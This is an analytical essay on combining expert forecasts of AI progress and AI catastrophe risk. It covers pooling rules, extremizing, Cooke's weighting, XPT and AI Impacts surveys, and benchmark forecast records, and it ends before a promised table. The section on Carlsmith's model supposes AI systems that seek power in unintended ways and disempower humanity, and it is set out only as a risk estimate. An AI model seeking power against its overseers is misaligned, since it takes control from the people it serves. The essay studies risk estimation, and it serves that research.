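The institute's paper originally misreported this 23% as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the question, which asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress.

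The share of panelists an expert expects to choose an outcome can be far from the probability the expert gives that outcome. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%, more than twice the expert's probability.

The institute corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute had asked about votes so that it could score the forecasts even if people later disagreed about which scenario had come true. But at least one superforecaster misread the question and gave a probability. The answers may therefore mix probabilities with predicted vote shares, which no pooling rule can separate.

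### The case against the linear pool

The linear pool can be too uncertain. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the most accurate way to combine forecasts, and cite Ranjan and Gneiting's *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010). Ranjan and Gneiting proved that if several different forecasts are each calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, any weighted average of them is underconfident and therefore not calibrated.

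Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two experts have separate pieces of evidence that would each justify a probability of 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they raise the odds to 49 to 9, or 84%. The linear pool gives 70%, as if the second expert had added nothing. With five such experts, the correct probability is 98.6%, but the linear pool still gives 70%.

Dates work the same way. Suppose an event is expected in 2035, but hardware and software could each move the date earlier or later. The two shifts are independent, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 years. One expert knows that hardware will add 3 years and forecasts 2038. The other knows that software will add 2 years and forecasts 2037. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 2 years. With both delays, the event happens in 2040, later than either expert's central estimate. An equally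 weighted linear pool has a mean of 2037.5 because it averages the forecasts and cannot add the two delays together.

Averaging experts' quantiles can give a narrower forecast than the linear pool, which averages their probabilities. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the two methods always give the same mean and that quantile averaging never gives a larger variance. Quantile averaging also outperformed the linear pool on professional economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation.

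For yes-or-no events, a common remedy is extremizing, which means pushing the pooled probability away from 50%:

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Raising the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1 makes the forecast more extreme. With a = 2, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 84%, which is correct if two experts both started at 50% and each reached 70% from separate evidence.

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why moving a pooled forecast closer to 0% or 100% can make it more accurate. Random errors pull an average towards 50% because a forecast near 0% or 100% has more room to err in one direction than the other. Forecasters also stay cautious because they know they lack some of the evidence, but the group as a whole has more of it than each member does. The median largely avoids the effect of random errors but does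 not correct for this caution.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a similar method in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*. They averaged the logarithms of the forecasters' odds and multiplied the result by a constant. On 69 geopolitical questions with more than 1,300 forecasters, their method was more accurate than several common pooling methods, including simple averages.

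### When a wider or narrower forecast is right

The two sides disagree about how much separate evidence the experts have and whether they have judged their own uncertainty correctly. A standard identity makes the second condition precise. For any set of forecasts,

average squared error of the experts = squared error of their mean + B

where B is again the variance between the experts. If the experts' stated uncertainty is right, their average squared error over many questions is W. The expected squared error of the panel's mean is then W − B, while the linear pool has a variance of W + B. In the example with two delays, W is 4 and B averages 2. The linear pool has an average variance of 6, three times the panel mean's actual squared error of 2.

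A squared error can't be negative, so B can't exceed W on average if the experts judge their uncertainty correctly. LEAP's split of 49% to 51% is almost at this limit. If that split is accurate, either the panel's average is almost always exactly right or the typical expert is overconfident. Overconfidence is much more plausible, although the fitted curves may also have understated W.

The linear pool has the right variance when the experts' average squared error is W + 2B, where W is their average stated variance and B is the variance of their means. With W and B equal, as in LEAP, that happens when the experts' typical errors are 1.7 times their stated standard deviations. The linear pool is too wide if their errors are smaller than that, and even the linear pool is too narrow if they are larger. The energy projections that Hammitt and Shlyakhter studied had errors almost three times as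 large as stated, judging by how many outcomes fell more than two stated standard deviations from the projection. Long-range AI forecasts resemble those projections more than they resemble the geopolitical questions used to test extremizing.

The right amount of extremizing depends on how much evidence the experts share. In a simple model with normally distributed evidence and even starting odds, the best multiplier a for the average log odds equals the effective number of sources. If the correlation between experts' evidence is 0.5, that number can't exceed 2, and a large panel's average forecast of 70% should be adjusted to about 84%. If the correlation is 0.2, the adjusted forecast should be almost 99%. Researchers can estimate a from many resolved questions, as Satopää and colleagues did, but nobody has a set of resolved long-range AI forecasts.

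Pushing probabilities away from 50% can also move them in the wrong direction. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and two experts each raise their estimate to 30% on separate evidence. Their combined evidence justifies a forecast of 62%. Extremizing with a = 2 instead lowers the forecast from 30% to 16%, because 30% is below 50%. The analyst should push away from the base rate rather than from 50%. This is especially important for catastrophes, to which experts give small probabilities.

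### Cooke's method

Another approach is to test the experts and give more weight to those who judge their uncertainty well. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the best-known version in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts answer seed questions, whose answers they don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their forecast.

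About 5% of true answers should fall below an expert's 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match these shares as badly as this expert did, or worse. It uses a chi-square approximation to the statistic

2N × Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ / pⱼ)

where N is the number of seed questions, sⱼ is the share of answers that fell in range j, and pⱼ is the share that should have.

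With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have two true answers fall outside their 90% ranges, one on each side. If the other 18 are split evenly above and below the expert's medians, the score is 1. With the same even splits, the score drops to 0.10 if six answers fall outside the ranges and to 0.0001 if ten do.

Cooke also measures information, meaning how concentrated an expert's forecasts are compared with a wide background distribution. An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The analyst then combines the forecasts in a linear pool. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores usually differ much less, so an expert can't make up for being wrong too often by being confident.

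Cooke's performance weights can be tested against equal weights on questions that were not used to set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, left out one seed question at a time and predicted it using weights set from the others. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, split the seed questions from 33 newer studies into training and test sets. Performance weights did better in 26, which is strong evidence that they help with questions similar to the seeds. Cooke co-wrote that comparison, but the more serious limitation is that both papers tested the weights only on seed questions and could not check the forecasts that the studies were commissioned to provide.

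This limitation matters for AI because experts' forecasts of next year's benchmark results can be scored long before their forecasts for 2050. LEAP offers a small test of whether people who are more accurate in the short run hold a particular view of AI. Murphy and colleagues had scores for 832 members of the public on 24 short-run questions about subjects such as temperatures and share prices. They compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half on 68 questions about AI. The two groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable on 50% of the AI questions. The more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%.

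Weighting these people by their scores would therefore not have moved the forecasts consistently in one direction. Questions about AI that experts answer would be better seed questions. Murphy and colleagues plan to score individual panelists as LEAP's questions resolve. Those scores would make a version of Cooke's method possible and show whether the typical expert is as overconfident as the variance split suggests.

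### AI Impacts' fitted curves

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when machines would outperform humans at all work. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 results. Half of the respondents gave the probability of reaching that milestone within each of three fixed numbers of years, and half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averaged the resulting probabilities for each year, a method called linear pooling.

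A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't match three answers exactly. In one poor fit, a respondent's probability of 90% became 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that matched every answer, but the pooled forecast barely changed.

The pooling rule matters more. Adamczewski couldn't average the years because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. For a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the mean answer was 784,000 years and the median was 70. The geometric mean of odds also failed, because a single probability of exactly 0% or 100% determines the result. When he capped extreme answers at 10% and 90%, the geometric mean was close to the linear pool.

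He chose the median, though he had very little confidence that it was an improvement. The median gives later dates than the linear pool for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, so the forecast looks more certain. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, many respondents gave probabilities near zero and many others near one. The linear pool reflects both groups, while the median can jump from one group to the other when a few people change their minds.

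The wording of the question affected the forecast even more than the pooling rule did. AI Impacts asked some respondents about all tasks and others about all occupations. The linear pool reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although the two achievements should be nearly the same. For tasks, the median respondent also put a 50% probability at 20 years when asked for years, but at 40 years when asked for probabilities.

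Adamczewski gave the two wordings equal weight and combined all the answers using the median. This put the probability of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. He recommends publishing the spread of individual forecasts alongside these dates. The middle half of forecasts ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. AI Impacts had instead drawn a 95% bootstrap interval around the average. That interval is narrow because the survey was large, and Adamczewski worried that casual readers would mistake it for the range of expert opinion. A band showing the range of opinion at the 95% level would have covered almost the whole chart.

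### Epoch AI's weighted review

Epoch AI combined published forecasts of transformative or general AI, most from 2022 or earlier. Eight staff members weighted each forecast by how trustworthy they found it, and Epoch AI averaged their weights. It pooled five quantitative models separately from five forecasts based on judgement.

The paper combined the models' forecasts with a linear pool, because each model starts from different assumptions and its weight can stand for the probability that those assumptions are right. It combined the judgement-based forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, because each forecaster had already considered many kinds of evidence.

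| Group | Pooling rule | Probability by 2050 | Median year | 10% to 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Linear pool | 27% | 2089 | 2032 to 3022 |
| Judgement | Geometric mean of odds | 57% | 2045 | 2025 to 2107 |

The weights had a large effect on the result, and averaging them hides how much the staff disagreed. Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates when developers could afford as much computing as human intelligence might require, received an average weight of 0.50, but individual staff members' weights ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. Using their own weights, the staff member who trusted it least would get a probability of about 16% for 2050 from the five models, and the one who trusted it most would get about 41%.

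Epoch AI warns that the choice of pooling rule matters even more. The five models' median years ranged from 2052 to beyond 3000. With Epoch AI's weights, the weighted median of those years is between 2052 and 2064, the linear pool gives 2089, and averaging the years gives a date after 2100.

The judgement-based forecasts also overlap with the models. Cotra's personal forecast is an update of her own model, and Holden Karnofsky, another of the five forecasters, drew on several of the models. Multiplying the densities, or extremizing the pooled odds as if all the evidence were separate, would count some of it twice. The geometric mean of odds avoids this because its weights add up to one. But it doesn't add the disagreement between forecasters to the uncertainty, so the range in the table is narrower partly because of the pooling rule, and not only because the forecasters agree better.

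## Expert estimates of catastrophic risk

When an expert puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, that single number already reflects everything the expert is unsure about. Unlike a forecast date, which can be given with a range, it has no standard error, so an analyst can't weight it by inverse variance. The error bars on published risk estimates measure sampling variation, which is how much a group's figure might change if similar people had answered instead.

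The outcome will also provide very little evidence about which forecasts were better. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score them. If it survives to 2100, a forecaster who put the risk of extinction at 0.38% will have given survival a probability of 99.62%, and one who put it at 3% will have given survival 97%. Survival would therefore favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03. A forecaster who cares only about their score does best by forecasting 0%, because forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives.

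For forecasts beyond 2030, the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters scored higher than experts, and that people with high scores gave lower estimates of risk. In the top-scoring fifth of each group, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, far below the medians for the whole groups, but the expert figure comes from only five people. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting each other, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Reciprocal scoring can reward people for knowing their colleagues' opinions even when those opinions are wrong.

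### XPT's estimates and their intervals

XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The medians for AI were:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
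| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The organisers also published 95% intervals for each group's median. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the upper end was only about twice the lower end for superforecasters and three times for experts. As with the LEAP panel, these intervals can be narrow even when individual answers differ greatly.

If 88 people's answers are sorted from lowest to highest, a standard 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the 35th answer to the 54th. The 34 lowest answers don't affect the interval as long as they stay below the 35th, whether they are one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Two groups can therefore have narrow intervals that are far apart.

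Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed 163 individual XPT forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, converted into annual risks. Seven were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Among the rest, the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th.

Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which narrowed the gap from about ninefold to sixfold. The comparison is rough because the later question covered extinction from any cause, but it suggests how much newer evidence about AI progress might move the 2022 forecasts. A typical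 superforecaster who has since become certain that artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2070, but has not otherwise changed their mind, would now give a probability of about 1%.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and the effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a major threat.

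### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer for extinction or severe disempowerment from AI was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The question came from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, since people worried about AI are more likely to attend such an event. It also lists changes in wording, the use of ranges instead of free answers, and more than two years of progress in AI. The survey can't separate these causes, so the difference in medians is poor evidence that AI researchers have become more worried.

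Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean probability of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as of March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The AI figure is close to the XPT experts' median, but the agreement may be partly accidental because the Metaculus figure is a mean.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts to find out why their estimates of catastrophic risk range from practically zero to 99%. It found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study it. An analyst who gives more weight to people familiar with AI safety will get a higher estimate in either case, but the extra weight is justified only if learning about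 the subject makes people more worried.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. When XPT's organisers surveyed the public about extinction from any cause, the median was 5% among people who answered in percentages. Another group answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of very unlikely events, and their median was about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but nobody ran this test on them. *Is it so much to ask* raises a similar problem with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose forecasts for automating all tasks and all occupations were 69 years apart. It interprets the gap as a sign that the respondents had not thought carefully about their answers.

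### Three ways to average probabilities

Suppose four experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Their arithmetic mean is 61.1 / 4 = 15.3%. The median is halfway between the two middle answers, at 5.5%. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p into odds of p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the fourth root and converts back:

pooled odds = (0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/4) = 0.0326

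This is a probability of 3.2%. The three summaries respond very differently to extreme answers:

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Lowest changed to one in a million | 15.3% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Highest changed to 90% | 25.3% | 5.5% | 5.3% |

The arithmetic mean is the linear pool applied to a yes-or-no event, so it is right if one expert is correct and each is equally likely to be that expert. When readers debated this in the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay about risk estimates, one imagined an event whose probability is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and a bet that wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't. The chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 9%, so someone who relied on it would turn the bet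 down.

The geometric mean of odds is more suitable if the experts have mostly the same evidence and their answers differ because of random errors in judging it. People estimating the probability of rare events tend to be off by a factor rather than by a fixed number of percentage points. In the example, the arithmetic mean would be almost the same whether an expert answered 0.1% or one in a million, although those answers differ by a factor of a thousand. But a single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, as in the AI Impacts survey.

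The median limits the effect of careless or extreme answers, and XPT's organisers used it for their main results. But it doesn't reflect how high the high estimates are, which matters if the people who gave them might be right. With an even number of experts, there can also be more than one possible median. Any figure between 1% and 10% divides these four experts equally, and the midpoint of that range is 5.5% on a linear scale but 3.2% on a logarithmic one.

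Grilo summarised the XPT forecasts of extinction from AI in three ways, excluding forecasts of exactly zero because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. The mean annual risk was 0.120%, the median 0.0129% and the geometric mean of odds 0.0055%. Over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, these compound to about 9%, 1% and 0.4%. The highest annual figure is 22 times the lowest, so changing the summary method can shift the estimate far more than moving across an interval whose ends differ by a factor of two or three. Grilo points out that the choice of whom to believe matters even more, because individual forecasts differ by a factor of up to 489,000.

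The XPT's two sides did not converge, which is some evidence against treating their differences as random error. People who had merely misjudged shared evidence should have moved closer after discussing it, though stubbornness or fatigue after months of work may explain why they didn't. But if the two sides hold rival theories of how AI will develop, the arithmetic mean of their estimates, weighted by how plausible each theory is, is the better guide for decisions.

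### Models that multiply several steps

Instead of asking for the total risk, an analyst can divide the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report is the best-known example. It concerns AI systems that have advanced skills, make plans and understand their strategic situation. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
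|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% |

The product is 13.5%. The argument has two further steps: these systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and this outcome is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's total was about 5%, so he gave the last two steps a combined probability of just under 40%. He later raised the total to about 10%.

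Breaking the question into parts helps people see where they disagree, but small errors in the same direction accumulate. Adding 10 percentage points to each of the four probabilities in the table raises their product from 13.5% to 25.3%.

Critics also object that a long list of required steps pushes the final estimate down. People who are unsure often give answers near 50%, or forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Six answers of 50% multiply to a 1.6% risk. If the analyst instead listed six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same answers would give a 98.4% risk. A respondent who knew nothing could therefore appear very optimistic or very pessimistic depending on how the analyst framed the question. The list also covers only one route to disaster and leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe.

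*A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a discussion of this problem. The participants thought Carlsmith's model leaned towards optimism because humanity survives if any one step fails. They preferred to balance it with a pessimistic model rather than replace it with one that was equally one-sided. In the example with answers of 50%, weighting the two versions equally gives a risk of 50%, which at least removes the effect of the arrangement. The participants also suggested giving the model's result no more weight than outside considerations, such as market interest rates, which they thought pointed to a lower risk.

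### Simulating disagreement about the steps

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argued that uncertainty about each step changes the conclusion. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about steps like Carlsmith's, assuming that AI is invented. Multiplying a typical answer for each step gave a risk of 18.7%. He then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which drew a random respondent's answer separately for each step and multiplied the answers. More than half of the results were below 3%, and their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%.

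Low answers have more influence than high ones in such a product. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a final draw of 100% would leave that unchanged. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that research should try to establish whether we do. He recommended preparing separate strategies for low-risk and high-risk worlds instead of one strategy for an average risk that may not match either.

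One commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* objected that 7.6% of the simulations gave a risk above 35%. Those simulations alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7% to the total probability, more than the headline figure of 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of all the simulations was 9.65%. Bates replied that the full distribution mattered more to him than any summary of it, but agreed that the choice of mean determined whether his essay should change anyone's betting odds.

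Another reader doubted that the simulated results describe possible worlds. One respondent may say 50% because the outcome depends on luck, and another because the problem is either almost certainly solvable or almost certainly hopeless. Only the second thinks we live in either a safe world or a dangerous one, but both give the same answer in the survey. The spread of the simulations therefore shows how much respondents disagree, but not how much of the risk is already settled. The result also depended heavily on a few respondents. When Bates removed the most extreme answers at a reader's suggestion, the geometric mean rose to around 7%.

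The simulation also treats a respondent's answers to different steps as unrelated. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the uncertainty in the total risk p is

Var(ln p) = Σ Var(ln qᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(ln qᵢ, ln qⱼ)

where qᵢ is the probability of step i and the second sum covers each pair of steps once. Drawing the steps independently sets every covariance to zero. If people who expect one step also tend to expect the others, this makes the result too narrow.

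Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and half of the experts give each step a 20% chance while the other half give each step an 80% chance.

| Result | Each expert's answers kept together | Steps drawn independently |
|---|---|---|
| Possible risks | 0.8% or 51.2% | 0.8%, 3.2%, 12.8% or 51.2% |
| Probability of a risk above 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 |
| Standard deviation | 25.2 points | 15.4 points |
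| Arithmetic mean | 26.0% | 12.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.4% | 6.9% |

Independent draws combine one expert's optimism about the first step with another's pessimism about the second, which produces middling risks that no expert believes in. They also halve the arithmetic mean but barely change the geometric mean of odds, so an analyst who reports only the geometric mean could miss the problem.

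Bates's respondents showed some correlation between their answers. Ten of the 42 gave at least one answer below 10%, and five of those gave two or more. Bates would have expected about one person to give two or more if the answers were unrelated. He acknowledged that correlated answers were a serious weakness of his method. An analyst can largely avoid this problem by multiplying each respondent's answers together before pooling the products. For Bates's survey, this gives a geometric mean of odds of 2.3% instead of 1.6%, though he thought missing answers might account for the difference.

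A model's step probabilities can also be derived from the totals they seem to support. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses illustrative step probabilities chosen to match published estimates, including the superforecasters' 0.38%. This is a reasonable way to compare what different people might believe, but pooling the model's result with the superforecasters' estimate would count that estimate twice.

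### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk

By 2025, 38 of XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes, so it was possible to check whether weighting experts by their record, as Cooke's method does, would favour high or low estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of various long-run risks, and found that the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

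Weighting participants by their record would therefore probably not raise or lower the combined estimate much, but it would make the estimate noisier. For example, using only the most accurate quarter of a group roughly doubles the standard error of the median.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant. With 169 participants, an observed correlation of exactly zero would have a 95% interval from about −0.15 to 0.15. If the logarithms of XPT's forecasts were normally distributed, the 489,000-fold range would imply a standard deviation of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If accuracy were also normally distributed, the most accurate quarter of participants would average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.15, their typical risk estimate would then differ from the group's by 1.27 × 0.15 × 1.7 = 0.32 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about two.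 A difference of that size is compatible with the data, but it is much smaller than the eightfold gap between the superforecasters' and experts' medians.

The questions may also have tested the wrong skills. Some were about the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, and someone can forecast these well without knowing whether people could control a very capable AI.

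A more relevant question, due to resolve in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine; if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09. Even a result favouring the experts would mainly be evidence about how soon such AI arrives, and the two groups also disagreed about how dangerous it would be once it exists.

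### Acting on unreliable probabilities

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not use these estimates to justify restricting people's freedom. One example is limits on releasing AI models openly, which the paper says would impose real burdens because of a risk that reasonable people can dismiss. The paper does not object to risk forecasts as academic work, and accepts that they may help companies and other private decision-makers.

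A government that ignores the figures still has to decide how much caution is worthwhile. It can instead ask what level of risk would change its decision. *The Economics of p(doom)* takes this approach, examining how high a probability of extinction a society should tolerate in return for the faster growth AI might bring. If the highest tolerable probability were 0.01%, every XPT median for extinction by 2100 would exceed it, and the government would not need to choose between them. If it were 1%, the decision would depend on whether the superforecasters or the experts are right.

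The experts and superforecasters in XPT often agreed about priorities despite their different estimates. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different existential risks. They disagreed only when asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on such risks. The experts still put AI first, but the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

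## How pooled AI forecasts compared with outcomes

Nobody can yet score forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, but the outcomes of many shorter-range AI forecasts are now known. We can use them to check how well groups of forecasters judged their own uncertainty and whether the corrections for overconfidence would have helped.

### Calibration, coverage and the interval score

Forecasters are calibrated if events to which they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. For ranges, the equivalent measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the range, which should be about 90% for 90% intervals. But a forecaster can get good coverage without knowing anything. Someone forecasting test scores could answer "0% to 100%" nine times and "exactly 3%" the tenth time, and coverage would be about 90%.

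The interval score charges for width as well as for misses. For an interval from l to u with a stated level of 1 − α,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

where the distance is zero if the interval contains the outcome. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each point of a miss costs 20 points. For a 50% interval it costs 4. Suppose an AI scores 50% on a test. A 90% interval of 40% to 60% gets a score of 20, and one of 0% to 100% gets 100. An interval of 30% to 45% is only 15 points wide but misses by 5, so it gets 115.

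This rule rewards honest forecasts. Raising the upper end of a 90% interval by one point adds one point to the penalty for width, but removes 20 points of penalty if the outcome lies above the interval. These effects balance on average when the probability of a higher outcome is 5%, so forecasters do best by stating their real 95th percentile as the upper end.

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

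Small samples provide little evidence about coverage. Intervals that contain only 70% of outcomes in the long run will contain at least nine outcomes in a sample of ten about 15% of the time, even if the outcomes are independent.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The researchers gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with events up to February 2023. He judged that 10 tasks had been achieved, with a 90% interval from 7 to 15, and that the researchers had expected about 9.

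The survey respondents' pooled forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each one 1.5 times sooner. As a group, they therefore did not greatly overestimate or underestimate how long the tasks would take. Some judgements about whether a task had been achieved were subjective, because the survey asked what a leading laboratory could do within a year, while Levermore counted only public achievements.

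The researchers were much better at predicting how many tasks AI would achieve than which ones. Levermore rounded most probabilities down to the nearest figure in the survey. Joining each task's three points with straight lines instead gives an expected total of 9.2 tasks and a Brier score of 0.22. But giving every task the same 29% probability, the average of those forecasts, produces the same Brier score. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks would give a score of about 0.27 on average, so the researchers knew something about which tasks were easier. But they were too confident about the differences. They gave AI an 80% chance of beating humans at the game Angry Birds and a 14% chance of answering open-ended questions well, and Levermore judged that it had achieved only the second.

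Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than survey respondents expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. These errors cancelled out in the total, so an analyst who checked only the total would have put too much trust in the survey's forecasts for individual fields.

Another early record comes from a tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran from December 2018 to December 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that participants made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions about AI, with an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions resolved by then. This lower score does not show that the forecasts were better than those that scored 0.21, because some sets of questions are easier than others.

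### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition math problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reports the first results.

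The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the outcome was 68%. Both results were in the far upper tails of the pooled distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

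Google published the MATH result on the last day that counted. If it had appeared a day later, the forecasters' record would have looked much better, although their understanding of AI would have been the same.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide some distributions could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU outcome inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he was 90% sure the outcome would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast without such limits. AI's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

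The second round of forecasts was more accurate. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the MATH outcome of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast he had registered a year earlier, and the MMLU outcome at the 66th. Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's interval contained the MATH outcome but again missed on MMLU by a wide margin. Two questions are weak evidence of skill, but the results suggest that forecasters can learn from a large miss.

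Steinhardt also compared forecasts for MATH in 2024. He and the AI experts in XPT had almost the same median, 80.7% and 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. Under the Metaculus forecast from August 2023, the outcome had a 7% chance of exceeding his 95th percentile and a 15% chance of exceeding theirs. The 2.5-point difference matters this much because going from 95% to 97.5% means halving the number of mistakes. He attributed his wider range to practice, since new forecasters tend to underestimate how wide a 95% interval must be.

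### XPT's short-run questions

XPT's participants made their forecasts in 2022. By mid-2025, four of the resolved questions concerned AI's performance on tests and competitions, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

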